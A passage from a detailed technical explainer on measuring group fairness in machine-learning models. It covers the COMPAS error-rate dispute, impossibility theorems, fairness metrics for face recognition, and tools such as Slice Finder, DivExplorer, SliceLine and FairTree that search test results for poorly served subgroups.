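| Rearrested (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Precision | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |

Among people who were not rearrested, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high score. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score.

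Northpointe replied that the right test was predictive parity, which COMPAS passed because a medium or high score was about equally likely to be correct for black and white defendants. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp argued for calibration and found that COMPAS passed that test too. ProPublica's own figures also supported Northpointe, since the score ranked pairs of defendants in the right order 62.5% of the time for white defendants and 62.3% of the time for black defendants.

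Chouldechova showed that the two sides' findings were compatible. Because black defendants in the data had a higher rearrest rate than white defendants, a score with equal precision for both races had to have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both. If both races had had the whole sample's precision (61%) and false negative rate (37%), the difference in rearrest rates alone would have produced false positive rates of about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. That gap is 16 points, compared with 21 in the real data.

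False positives can lead to harsher sentences for defendants who would not have reoffended. That harm remains even if, as some critics concluded, the gap in false positive rates is no evidence of bias because an unbiased score would also produce one. Chouldechova calculated the effect for a court that gives one sentence to high scorers and a shorter one to everyone else. Among people who don't reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the races is the difference between the two sentences multiplied by the false positive gap. If high scorers got one year in prison and everyone else got none, black defendants who would not reoffend would spend about two and a half months longer in prison, on average, than their white counterparts.

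Chouldechova also found the gap even among people with few prior offenses and among those charged only with misdemeanors. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the unadjusted odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. After adjustment for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.72 times as high.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's dataset included too many people who had been rearrested, and put the overall rearrest rate at 36.2% instead of 45.1%. The correction changed precision but hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates. The false positive rate is calculated only from people who were not rearrested, and the false negative rate only from people who were, so both stay much the same when a dataset has too many people from one group. Precision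 is calculated from both groups together, so testers can't trust it when a test set has an unrealistic base rate.

The other weakness is that every measure uses arrests to stand in for crimes, and many offenders never get caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders of one race more often than those of another, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and nobody can calculate the true error rates from arrest records.

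### The same conflict without a cutoff

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, an equal average score across groups for people with the outcome, and an equal average score across groups for people without it. All three can hold at once only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate.

The reason is short enough to give here. If a score is calibrated, its average in a group equals the group's base rate, p. Call the average score x for people without the outcome and y for people with it. Then

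(1 − p)x + py = p

The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. But for given values of x and y, only one value of p satisfies the equation, unless prediction is perfect (x = 0 and y = 1). For example, if people without the outcome have an average score of 0.4, people with it must average 0.6 in a group with a base rate of 50%, but only 0.4 in a group with a base rate of 40%.

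The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including a judge's or a doctor's estimates. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can nearly hold only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal, so a tester can't avoid the conflict by allowing small violations.

Chouldechova describes three options for when base rates differ. A developer can keep precision and false positive rates equal across groups and let false negative rates differ, but for COMPAS this would mean missing about 70% of the black defendants who reoffend. A developer can also keep precision and false negative rates equal and let false positive rates differ. The third option is to equalize both error rates and let precision differ, for instance by using a different cutoff for each group. Chouldechova thinks the third option may be the best in some cases, because allowing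 small differences in precision leaves a lot of room to adjust the error rates.

### Differences and ratios

After choosing an error measure, a tester must also choose how to compare the groups. Suppose model A has error rates of 1% and 2% for two groups, and model B has error rates of 20% and 30%. Model B has the larger difference (10 percentage points against 1), but model A has the larger ratio (2 against 1.5). A program that ranks disparities by difference will list model B first, and one that ranks them by ratio will list model A first.

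The difference between two groups' error rates shows how many extra people a model fails. Per 100,000 members of the worse-served group, the first model makes 1,000 extra errors and the second makes 10,000. The ratio of the rates shows how much more likely an error is for a member of one group than the other, and it is more informative when errors are rare but severe. If the false match rate is one in a million for one group and one in ten thousand for another, the difference is only about 0.01 percentage points, but members of the second group are a hundred times as likely to match a stranger's face.

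Unlike differences, ratios have the drawback of depending on whether the tester counts failures or successes. If two groups have error rates of 20% and 30%, their success rates are 80% and 70%. The difference is 10 percentage points in both cases, but the ratio of the second group's rate to the first's is 1.5 for errors and 0.875 for successes. A ratio of 0.875 would pass the 0.8 threshold for selection rates in the US guidelines.

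### What to compare a group with

A tester can compare each group with a reference group, the best-served group, or the overall average. Using the average avoids treating the majority as the norm, but large groups pull it toward their own error rate. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation software, US standards for digital identity require that no group's error rate be more than 25% worse than the overall rate. Suppose a system has an error rate of 6% for one group of users and 4% for the other. If the worse-served group makes up 10% of users, the overall rate is 4.2%, so that group's rate is 43% above average and the system fails. The same system passes if that group makes up 90% of users, because the overall rate is then 5.8% and the group's rate is only 3% above it.

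Some measures also weight each gap by the size of the group. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) uses such a measure to search for unfair combinations of attributes. For false positives, it multiplies the distance between a group's rate and the overall rate by the share of the whole population who belong to the group and don't have the outcome. A 50-point gap with a 1% share gives 0.005, while a 2-point gap with a 40% share gives 0.008, so the second group looks worse off. Like a preference for large slices, this weighting gives steadier results but can hide a small group that the model serves badly.

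With more than two groups, the tester has to summarize several error rates. One common summary is the range, which is the largest rate minus the smallest. Another is the standard deviation, which reflects every group. The two measures can rank systems differently. Suppose one system has an error rate of 5% for seven groups and 15% for an eighth, while another has 6% for four groups and 14% for the other four. The first system has the larger range, 10 points against 8, but the smaller standard deviation, 3.3 points against 4.

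Any measure of spread can also favor a system that is equally bad for everyone. A system with a 9% error rate for every group has no spread, while one with 2% for most groups and 8% for the worst has a large spread, even though every group is better off with the second system. A tester can avoid this by looking at the worst group's error rate, which is lower for the second system. But the tester can't tell from that rate alone whether the worst group is an exception or the task is hard for everybody, so it makes sense to report the overall rate too.

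### One cutoff or several

The choice of cutoff affects both error rates and the gaps in those rates between groups. When ProPublica counted medium and high COMPAS scores as predictions of reoffending, black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to receive such a score. When it counted only high scores, they were three times as likely.

Testing face recognition with a separate cutoff for each group can hide a disparity. Suppose a system declares a match when two photographs score above 0.5 for similarity, and at that cutoff it wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 1,000 in one group and one in 100 in another. If testers raise the second group's cutoff to 0.6, the false match rates may become equal. But a door lock that uses 0.5 for everyone will still wrongly match strangers in the second group ten times as often.

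*DenseFace* (2026) criticizes a widely used benchmark for comparing accuracies after finding the best cutoff for each of four ethnic groups, because real systems can rarely use a different cutoff for each group. *DenseFace* applies one cutoff to everyone, set so that the system wrongly matches one in 1,000 pairs of white strangers. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) also reports results with separate cutoffs so that readers can compare them with older work, but it calls these results "overly optimistic" and advises against using them in future. It notes that the international standard on demographic differences in biometrics recommends a shared cutoff.

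Summaries that cover every possible cutoff carry a similar risk. The most common is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a system gives a higher score to a random true match than to a random false one. In *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026), the face matcher FaceNet had a higher AUC than another matcher, ArcFace, but ArcFace recognized more true matches at a false match rate of one in 1,000. This reversal appeared in essentially every resampling of the data. The comparison was between systems, but the same can happen between groups, so a tester who finds equal AUCs could miss a large gap in error rates at the cutoff in use.

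Lenders can in principle set a separate cutoff for each group, though US law generally forbids them to do so by race. Hardt and colleagues estimated how different rules would affect profit, using 301,536 credit scores from 2003 and four racial groups. They assumed a loan was profitable if the applicant had at least an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account. A single cutoff for everyone yielded 99.3% of the profit a lender could make by setting the most profitable cutoff for each race, but under it black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to get a loan than white or Asian ones. Equal opportunity yielded 92.8% of the maximum profit, equalized odds 80.2%, and equal approval rates 69.8%. Equalized odds reduced profit more than equal opportunity because the scores predicted default best for white people, and the rule stopped the lender from using that extra accuracy.

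For a test of an existing system, the cutoffs should be the ones the system actually uses, whether that means one or several.

### Fairness metrics for face recognition that disagree

Face recognition researchers have tried to combine all these choices into a single number. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) examines two proposed metrics, one from the Swiss research institute Idiap that uses the largest differences between groups, and one from NIST that uses the largest ratios. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes others, including one that compares the worst group with an average of all groups.

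*Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports on research by the testing company Fime and academic partners that found no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias in face recognition systems. The underlying paper, *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems*, compares 19 metrics under varied real-world conditions, concludes that the right metric depends on the type of bias, and offers a framework for choosing one. Fime sells testing services, so it benefits if customers think testing is difficult, but simple arithmetic supports its main conclusion.

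Suppose a system's false match rate is 0.001% for one group and 0.1% for another, and it fails to recognize 2% of the first group's rightful users and 3% of the second's. The groups differ by about 0.1 percentage points in false matches and 1 point in missed matches. With both errors weighted equally, the system scores 0.99 on Idiap's metric, where 1 is perfectly fair, and nearly all of the shortfall comes from the missed matches. But the second group's false match rate is 100 times the first's, while its missed match rate is 1.5 times the first's. The same system would therefore score as very unfair on a metric based on ratios, almost entirely because of the false matches.

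*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026), a different paper with a similar title, is much weaker evidence. Alsayed divided people in a set of face photographs by the first letter of their names and calculated an index of how much several measures disagreed. The index was above 1 for FaceNet, which Alsayed considers substantial disagreement. But in the paper's table of results, the four groups rank in the same order from best to worst on accuracy, false positives and false negatives. Applied to that table, the index is 0.91 if accuracy is left as it is, and 0.02 if accuracy is first converted into an error rate. So the reported disagreement may come largely from combining a measure where higher is better with measures where higher is worse. The table is also inconsistent, because it gives the first group an accuracy of 90%, while the group's false positive rate of 5% and false negative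 rate of 3% mean its accuracy must be between 95% and 97%.

The international standard for biometric testing calls for reporting each group's false match and false non-match rates, and the differences and ratios between groups, rather than a single metric.

### Which measure should decide

People who favor calibration or predictive parity argue that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that if the same score corresponds to different risks in two groups, anyone using it has a reason to treat members of the two groups differently. In Broward County, ProPublica found that 61.2% of the men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of the women. A judge who read the label the same way for both would therefore overestimate the danger from these women. The weakness of requiring calibration is that even a very crude score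 can be calibrated. A lender could pass the test by scoring every resident of a district at the district's average repayment rate, ignoring differences between individual borrowers.

One reason to compare error rates is that someone who would have repaid a loan doesn't deserve to be refused, and their risk of refusal should not depend on their race. Hardt and colleagues add an argument about incentives. A lender that predicts poorly for a small group may find it cheapest to refuse most of the group's members. An equal opportunity rule makes the lender bear the cost of its poor predictions, and the lender, unlike the applicants, can pay for better ones.

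Error rates can mislead too, because they depend on who is in the group. If police began arresting many more harmless people from one neighborhood, most of them would get low risk scores. The neighborhood's false positive rate would then fall, even though nobody's score had improved and many people were worse off.

Others would choose the measure according to what happens to the person. Chouldechova's calculation applies when a high score brings a harsher penalty. If a high score brings drug treatment or help finding work, a false positive may do little harm, while a false negative may deny someone support. In medicine, doctor and patient usually both want an accurate estimate of risk, which favors calibration. But once a clinic uses a cutoff to decide who gets a scan, the share of sick people it misses matters more. This approach seems the most useful for a tester looking for groups that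 a model fails, because it ties the measure to a harm that someone can describe. The tester must judge which harms count most, and should do so before seeing the results.

Hardt and colleagues also showed that whether a model is fair can't be determined from outcomes, predictions and group membership alone. They described two imaginary scores. One combines evidence about the individual, such as a financial record, with the person's group or a stand-in for it, such as the language spoken at home. The other uses only income, which affects repayment directly and differs between groups. Many people would object to the first score and accept the second. But Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that both cases produce exactly the same statistics, so any test that uses only those statistics gives the same result for both. To tell them apart, a tester has to know what the inputs mean and how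 they affect the outcome.

Whichever measure testers choose, they can publish each group's counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Readers can then calculate any measure based on yes-or-no predictions. ProPublica released its data, and Chouldechova used them to check both ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's.

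## Searching a table of results for the slices where a model fails

Once testers have chosen the columns and an error measure, a program can search for the slices where the model does worst. It needs a table with one row for each test case, columns that describe the case, and a final column that records how wrong the model was. Data-only testing uses only this table. The program has no information about what the columns mean, so it treats "disability = yes" the same way as "browser = Firefox".

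### The lattice of slices

*Model Slicing for Responsible AI* (Godfrey, Golab and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of 16 loan applicants that is small enough to search by hand. It has two sexes, three age bands and three ethnic groups. A slice either fixes a column at one value or leaves it open, so there are three choices for sex and four each for age and ethnicity, or 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 combinations. One of these leaves every column open and is the whole table, so there are 47 slices: 8 with one condition, 21 with two and 18 with three.

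These slices form a lattice, a network that links each slice to the slices that add one more condition. "Men aged 30 to 50" has two parents, "men" and "aged 30 to 50", and three children, one for each ethnic group. Slices can overlap, so a 40-year-old European man belongs to seven of them.

The model in this example was right about 13 of the 16 applicants, or 81%. All three errors were about men, so its accuracy was 67% for men and 100% for women. Its accuracy was 50% for men aged 30 to 50 and for European men, but each of those slices contains only four people, so one more or one fewer error would change the figure by 25 points.

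A slice can never be larger than its parents, so the program can skip counting many slices. Suppose it ignores slices with fewer than four people. All 8 slices with one condition are large enough, but only 2 of the 21 with two conditions are. Every slice with three conditions has a parent that is too small, so the program can rule out all 18 without counting anyone. Data miners developed this shortcut, known as Apriori, to find products that shoppers often buy together.

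Larger tables need such shortcuts. Twenty yes-or-no columns yield almost 3.5 billion slices. Limiting each slice to three conditions reduces the number to 9,920, which is why many tools set such a limit, although they then miss any group that takes more conditions to describe than the limit allows.

Unlike its size, a slice's error rate doesn't limit the error rates of its children. A slice with an average error rate can have one child with a very high rate and another with a very low one, so a program can't safely skip the children of a slice that looks fine. Search tools differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

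### Slice Finder

Chung and colleagues built a program called Slice Finder, which compares each slice with all the cases outside it. It first calculates an effect size, which measures how large the difference is:

φ = √2 × (average loss in the slice − average loss outside it) / √(variance in the slice + variance outside it)

An effect size of 1 means the two averages are one standard deviation apart. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the census data described earlier, the effect size was 0.28 for men and 0.33 for people with doctorates.

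The program then uses Welch's t-test to check whether chance could explain the difference:

t = (average loss in the slice − average loss outside it) / √(variance in the slice / cases in the slice + variance outside it / cases outside it)

Suppose the average loss is 0.5 in a slice and 0.3 elsewhere, with a variance of 0.16 in both. The effect size is 0.5, however many cases the slice contains. But in a test set of 10,000 cases, the t-statistic is about 5.0 for a slice of 100 cases and 1.6 for a slice of 10, which is too low to be significant at the usual 5% level.

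The search works down the lattice one level at a time:

1. List the slices with one condition, and set aside those with an effect size below a minimum that the user has chosen.
2. Sort the others by size, largest first. If two slices are equally large, put the one with the larger effect first.
3. Run the t-test on each slice in that order, and report those that pass.
4. Add one condition to each slice that failed either check, leaving out any new slice that lies inside a reported one. Go back to the first check with these longer slices.
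5. Stop after finding as many slices as the user asked for.

These are the first five slices that Slice Finder reported for the census data:

| Slice | People | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Married | 14,065 | 0.58 |
| Husbands | 12,463 | 0.52 |
| Wives | 1,406 | 0.46 |
| Capital gain of $3,103 | 94 | 0.87 |
| Capital gain of $4,386 | 67 | 0.94 |

The two slices with the largest effects come last because they are small, and the first three consist largely of the same people. Since "married" is already on the list, the search will never test "married and black and female", even if the model does far worse for that group.

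Testing one slice after another produces false alarms, and Slice Finder uses alpha-investing to limit them. The tester starts with a budget of permitted error, such as 5%. Each test risks some of the budget, and each discovery adds to it. The aim is to keep the expected number of false discoveries below a chosen fraction of the expected number of all discoveries. Unlike the standard corrections, alpha-investing doesn't require the tester to know beforehand how many slices the search will test.

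Slice Finder follows a policy called "best-foot-forward", which bets the entire budget on each test. Taken literally, this means that a single failed test uses up the budget. Slice Finder tests large slices first, so a small group may come up after the budget is gone and have no chance of passing.

To test the search, Chung and colleagues created slices with known problems by flipping the correct answers for half of the cases in them. The lattice search recovered these slices more accurately than a decision tree, because a tree sorts people into separate branches and can't report two slices that overlap. Searching 1/128 of the census data recovered most of what a search of all the data had found, with an accuracy score of 0.88. But the score counts the people in the slices, so large slices affect it most, and small ones may be missing from the sample.

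*AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan, 2022) describes a Google system that runs a similar search across many computers. When the lattice is too large to search fully, the system looks at the slices that were not significant and subdivides those with the lowest p-values first, assuming they are the most likely to contain a significant slice. On 3,918 census records, an exhaustive search tested 63,861 slices in 412,000 seconds of processor time and found 303 on which the model did significantly worse. The prioritized search tested 30,308 slices in 51,000 seconds and found 374. On two larger datasets, the exhaustive search did not finish within eight hours, but the prioritized search did.

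Many of the 303 slices AutoSlicer found could be false alarms. It counts any slice with a p-value below 0.01, and about 640 of 63,861 harmless slices would pass that threshold by chance, roughly half of them because their accuracy looked too low.

### DivExplorer

In *Looking for Trouble*, Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis show what a search can miss if it stops at the first bad slice. They filled a table of 50,000 rows and ten columns, named a to j, with random zeros and ones. The model is wrong half the time when a, b and c are all equal, and right otherwise.

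| Slice | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Whole table | 12.5% |
| Any one condition, such as a = 0 | 12.5% |
| Two of the three columns equal, such as a = 0 and b = 0 | 25% |
| All three equal, such as a = 0, b = 0 and c = 0 | 50% |

A tester who checked one column at a time would find nothing. Slice Finder stopped after reporting the six pairs, because the model already did badly enough on them to pass its checks. It found the two triples only after the researchers raised the minimum effect size to 1.65, and a tester working with real data wouldn't know to do that.

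Their own tool, DivExplorer, searches without stopping early and lists every slice that contains at least a minimum share of the data, which the user sets. It uses the algorithms that find frequent combinations of products in shopping baskets. For each slice it reports the divergence, which is the slice's error rate minus the rate for the whole test set. It counts errors while it counts cases, so measuring divergence adds less than 7% to the running time. With a minimum share of 1%, it took under 20 seconds on five of six datasets.

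The researchers applied DivExplorer to 6,172 defendants from the COMPAS data. They counted only a high score as a prediction of reoffending, so the overall false positive rate was 8.8%, much lower than in ProPublica's main analysis. Among slices with at least 10% of the defendants, the highest rate was 30.8%, a divergence of 22 percentage points from the overall rate. That slice was black men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offenses.

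In *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (2021), the same researchers lowered the minimum to 1.75%, or about 100 people. The highest false positive rate was now 68%, for men under 25 with more than three prior offenses, who made up about 2% of the defendants. Unlike the slice found with the higher minimum, this one was not defined by race, so the minimum size affected which group came out worst as well as how large the gap was.

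DivExplorer also divides a slice's divergence among its conditions, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It adds the conditions in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the divergence. For example, suppose a model's error rate is 6 points above average for disabled people, 2 points above for people in Wales, and 16 points above for disabled people in Wales. Disability adds 6 points when it is added first and 14 when it is added second, so its share of the 16 points is 10, and the remaining 6 are attributed to living in Wales.

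| Order | Added by disability | Added by Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Disability first | 6 | 10 |
| Wales first | 14 | 2 |
| Average | 10 | 6 |

The two averages add up to the full 16 points. For the black men aged 25 to 45, a record of more than three offenses contributed most to the divergence, followed by race. Sex contributed little. For the men under 25, age and prior record contributed about equally.

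These figures divide a gap but don't show what caused it. If two conditions pick out the same people, each gets half the credit it would get alone, so adding a redundant column can make an attribute look less important.

DivExplorer can also find conditions that shrink a gap, because it searches every slice above the minimum size. The false positive rate was 6.2 points above average for black men, but only 0.9 points above average for black men with no prior offenses. Another measure averages a condition's contribution over all the slices it could join. By that measure, being black raised the false positive rate almost as much as having more than three prior offenses.

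An exhaustive search can produce too many slices to read. DivExplorer listed 4,534 for false positives in the census data. It can shorten the list by dropping any slice with a condition whose removal would barely change the divergence. With a threshold of 5 points, this left 40 slices.

In a small user study, Pastor and colleagues trained a model on data in which they had labeled everyone who was over 45 and charged with a misdemeanor as a reoffender. They asked 35 computer science students to find the affected group. Of those who saw DivExplorer's results, 89% named the group or one of its two conditions, compared with 20% of those who saw only examples of right and wrong predictions. Most students who saw Slice Finder's results named only one of the conditions, because the program had reported each condition separately and stopped.

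### SliceLine

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, also worried that Slice Finder's early stopping could hide the slices with the largest errors. Their program gives every slice a single score and returns those with the highest:

sc = α × (slice error / average error − 1) − (1 − α) × (n/|S| − 1)

Here n is the number of cases in the test set and |S| is the number in the slice. The first term raises the score of slices with high error rates, the second lowers the score of small slices, and α sets the weight of each. The full test set scores zero, and the program reports only slices that score above zero. Chung and colleagues had considered a weighted sum of this kind but rejected it because users would find it hard to choose the weight.

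The program can use the score to skip large parts of the lattice without missing any slice that qualifies. A slice can't have more cases or more errors than any of its parents. Suppose a test set has 10,000 cases and 1,000 errors, and a slice has one parent with 2,000 cases and 280 errors and another with 300 cases and 30 errors. The slice can have at most 300 cases and 30 errors. With α at 0.95, no slice within those limits can score higher than −1.6, so the program discards it and everything below it without examining any of the cases. Once the program has as many slices as the user wants, it also discards any that can't beat the lowest score on the list.

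The researchers duplicated the rows and columns of a table of 397 salary records to make the search harder. When they turned off pruning and the removal of duplicate slices, the program ran out of memory after four levels. With both turned on, it searched census data for slices of up to three conditions in 5.6 seconds, and 192 million records of clicks on online advertisements for slices of up to six conditions in under 45 minutes.

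Much of the speed on the click data came from the minimum slice size. By default, a slice must contain at least 1% of the data and at least 32 cases. For the click data, 1% is 1.9 million records, and only 209 of about 76 million single conditions matched that many. If each record were a person, the search would have ignored a group of 1.8 million people.

### What a ranking rule does to a small group

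Suppose a model makes errors on 10% of 10,000 cases. Slice A has 2,000 cases and an error rate of 14%. Slice B consists of 100 disabled users and has an error rate of 40%.

| | Slice A | Slice B |
|---|---|---|
| Slice error / average error − 1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| n/\|S\| − 1 | 4 | 99 |
| Score with α = 0.95 | 0.38 − 0.20 = 0.18 | 2.85 − 4.95 = −2.10 |
| Score with α = 0.99 | 0.396 − 0.04 = 0.36 | 2.97 − 0.99 = 1.98 |

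Sagadeeva and Boehm set α to 0.95 in most of their experiments. At that setting, SliceLine reports slice A and leaves out slice B, although the model is wrong about the disabled users in slice B four times as often as average. With α at 0.99, slice B ranks first. The order changes at about 0.973, and a tester can't determine from the data whether to set α above or below that value. Slice B also has exactly the minimum of 100 users, so with one fewer, SliceLine would leave it out at any α.

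Rearranging the formula shows how many errors a slice needs in order to score above zero:

share of all errors > (1 − α)/α + (2α − 1)/α × share of all cases

With α at 0.95, SliceLine includes a slice only if its share of all errors is more than 5.3% plus 0.95 times its share of the cases. Slice B has 1% of the cases, so it would need more than 6.2% of the errors, but it has only 4%. In a test set of 10,000 people with an error rate of 20%, SliceLine would leave out a group of 100 even if the model were wrong about every member, because those 100 errors would be only 5% of the 2,000 total.

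Lower values of α are stricter still. The paper's outline of the algorithm lists α = 0.5, but at that value a slice would need more than 100% of the errors, so none can qualify. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) gives SliceLine's default as 0.6, which requires a slice to contain more than two-thirds of all errors. A low α would exclude nearly all small groups, even though the Python package sliceline has a default minimum size of only 10 cases.

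The other tools would treat the same two slices differently. With errors as the loss, Slice Finder computes an effect size of 0.16 for slice A and 0.75 for slice B. It would report only slice B if the minimum effect size were 0.4. Lowering the minimum to 0.1 would let both through, with slice A listed first because it is the larger slice. DivExplorer would rank slice B first, at 30 points above average compared with 4 for slice A, but only if the user set the minimum share at 1% or lower.

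Slice A could reasonably rank first, since it has 80 more errors than it would have at the average rate, while slice B has only 30 more. But any ranking rule depends on a judgement about how much small groups count, and testers who keep the default settings accept that judgement, whether or not they notice it.

### FairTree

Slice Finder's lattice search, DivExplorer and SliceLine require testers to divide continuous columns such as age into bins. Pastor and colleagues point out that when a bin is split, at least one part must have a gap at least as large as the original bin's, because the original gap is a weighted average of the gaps in the parts. But narrower bins contain fewer cases, and some may fall below the minimum size.

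Debelak avoids bins by adapting a method that psychologists use to check whether exam questions are harder for some groups than for others of equal ability. The main version of FairTree uses a fluctuation test. For age, it works like this:

1. Subtract the true value from the prediction for each person, which gives the residual.
2. Subtract the average residual from each one, and sort the people by age.
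3. Add up the results from the youngest person to the oldest, keeping a running total.
4. Divide the running total by the residuals' standard deviation times the square root of the number of people.
5. Find the point where the result is furthest from zero. A distance above 1.358 is significant at the 5% level.

If the model is equally biased at every age, the running total fluctuates around zero. If its predictions are too high for young people, the total rises through the younger ages and then falls, so the peak marks the age at which to split the data.

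Suppose we test a model on 400 people, of whom 100 are under 25. Its predictions are 0.3 too high on average for those 100 and right on average for the others, and the standard deviation within each group is 0.5. Leaving random variation aside, the peak is about 2.2, well above the threshold. If only 25 of the 400 people were under 25, the peak would be about 0.7, and the test would probably miss the same bias.

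FairTree runs the test on each column, splits the data on the column with the strongest evidence, and repeats the process in both parts. It corrects the threshold for the number of tests. Categories such as regions have no natural order, so FairTree sorts them by average residual using half the data and runs the test on the other half.

FairTree also distinguishes bias from high variance. In Debelak's example of automated essay grading, a model is biased against non-native speakers if it consistently marks them too low. If it grades some of them accurately and others arbitrarily, it has high variance for that group. To detect a change in variance, FairTree runs a second test on the squared residuals. If the first test found a bias, FairTree subtracts each side's average residual before squaring, so that the bias doesn't look like extra variance. Bias may call for a change in how developers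 train the model, while high variance often means they need more or better data about the group.

Debelak used simulated essay grades to compare the fluctuation test with SliceLine and a second version of FairTree. This version of FairTree shuffles people's group labels thousands of times to see how large a gap chance can produce. The table shows how often each method reported a difference.

| Simulated data | Fluctuation test | Shuffling test | SliceLine, α = 0.9 |
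|---|---|---|---|
| 100 essays, no difference | 2.0% | 4.4% | 94.3% |
| 1,000 essays, no difference | 4.6% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 500 essays, bias of 0.2 against half | 93.5% | 9.0% | 33.9% |
| 500 essays, bias of 0.25 against 100 | 90.8% | 28.2% | 3.1% |
| 500 essays, bias of 0.25 against 50 | 31.5% | 19.2% | 5.2% |

With α at 0.6, SliceLine found nothing in any of these simulations, as expected from the formula. The 94.3% rate of false alarms on 100 essays weakens Sagadeeva and Boehm's argument that minimum slice sizes and human inspection would make false discoveries unlikely. But Debelak allowed slices as small as 10 essays, and their minimum of 32 would have removed many of the small slices that look bad by chance.

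The comparison also favors the fluctuation test because that test uses residuals, which show whether a grade was too high or too low, while SliceLine received only squared errors. Before rounding, a bias of 0.25 raises the average squared error only from 0.25 to about 0.31, which is much harder to detect than the bias in the residuals. The results are good evidence for the fluctuation test when a model gives one group consistently higher or lower scores, but weaker evidence of how well SliceLine ranks large differences in error rates.

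The fluctuation test identified the problem correctly 89% of the time when the simulated groups differed only in bias, 83% when they differed only in variance, and 80% when they differed in both. In a simulation where the bias affected only students under 15, the test picked out age every time, while SliceLine, which had to use four age bins, did so in 2% of cases.

The fluctuation test did worse when two attributes were related. In one simulation, the model graded essays on one topic too low, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. The test always detected a problem, but it identified the topic as the source only 66% of the time. A tester could easily have concluded that the model was biased by sex.

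Debelak also tried FairTree on about 9,000 census records, after adding a constant error to the predictions for people under 25 and random noise to those for people who worked more than 55 hours a week. Both versions detected the two changes and correctly ignored a column of shuffled ages. The fluctuation test took 22 milliseconds and the shuffling test 26 seconds. But the fluctuation test reported both bias and variance for each change, probably because even trivial differences are statistically significant in a sample this large.

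When Debelak replaced exact ages and hours with ten-unit bins, FairTree placed the break at 35 instead of 25 because one bin combined people on both sides of the true boundary. On the same binned data, SliceLine with α set to 0.9 missed both changes and reported men as the problem slice.

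## Steering the search towards socially important groups

The programs in the previous section give no priority to a column that records disability. Testers can prioritize particular groups by restricting the search to certain attributes, having software suggest groups for a person to choose from, or asking a language model where the tested model is likely to fail.

### FairTest

In FairTest, a tool built by Tramèr and colleagues, the tester gives each column a role before the search begins. Protected attributes, such as sex or race, are those whose effect the tester wants to check. FairTest may use contextual attributes, such as region or job, to divide people into smaller groups. Explanatory attributes are those the tester accepts as reasons for results to differ. The tester also chooses whether to check a decision, such as a price, or the model's error for each person. Tramèr and colleagues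 call the check on errors "error profiling".

The program then looks for parts of the population where the output depends most strongly on a protected attribute. It measures this association in a way that suits the data, for example by the difference between two groups' rates, or by correlation if the tester wants to know whether errors grow with age. The search works like this:

1. Measure the association in the whole population.
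2. For each contextual attribute, divide people by its values and measure the association in each part.
3. Choose the attribute whose parts have the highest average association. Stop if no attribute gives a higher average than the undivided population.
4. Repeat the process within each part, down to a minimum of 100 people or a maximum of five divisions.

Suppose a model's error rate is 4 points higher for disabled people than for others. If the gap is 4 points for both men and women, dividing people by sex leaves the average gap at 4. If the gap is 2 points in England and 14 in Wales, the average rises to 8, so the program divides people by country and continues the search from there. This average gives Wales as much weight as England, even if England has five times as many people in the test. SliceLine's score, by contrast, penalizes small groups.

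FairTest checks its candidate groups on people it has set aside, to filter out associations that arose by chance. It reports a group only if the association there is stronger than in the larger groups that contain it. In one set of census records, the search produced 108 candidates, of which 57 passed the check and 10 reached the report. The smallest reported group had 104 people.

Testers must also say in advance how many rounds of testing they plan, because a question prompted by one result needs fresh data. FairTest reserves separate test data for each round, so each round has fewer people. In a simulation of online prices, planning for three rounds instead of one reduced the number of reported groups from 21 to 13, though the worst-affected group stayed the same.

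That simulation imitated the office-supply chain Staples, which had offered discounts to online customers who lived near a competitor's store. Across the US population, 6% of people with incomes below $50,000 and 6% of people with higher incomes got the high price. Among white Californians, it was 8% of the lower-income group and 4% of the higher-income group, and among black men in New York it was 4% and 1%. This test measured outcomes, but FairTest can search for differences in error rates in the same way.

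An apparent disparity can disappear when the test accounts for an explanatory attribute. Tramèr and colleagues ran FairTest on Berkeley's graduate admissions data from 1973. In the test data, the university admitted 32% of women and 48% of men. Once they made the department an explanatory attribute, the difference between the sexes was no longer significant, with a p-value of 0.80. The only department with a significant gap admitted 85% of women and 63% of men.

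Listing an attribute as explanatory can hide a real problem. Suppose a model makes more errors on elderly patients because they have more illnesses. If the tester lists the number of illnesses as explanatory, FairTest may find no remaining link between age and error, even though elderly patients still get worse predictions. Tramèr and colleagues leave the question of which explanations are acceptable to law and policy.

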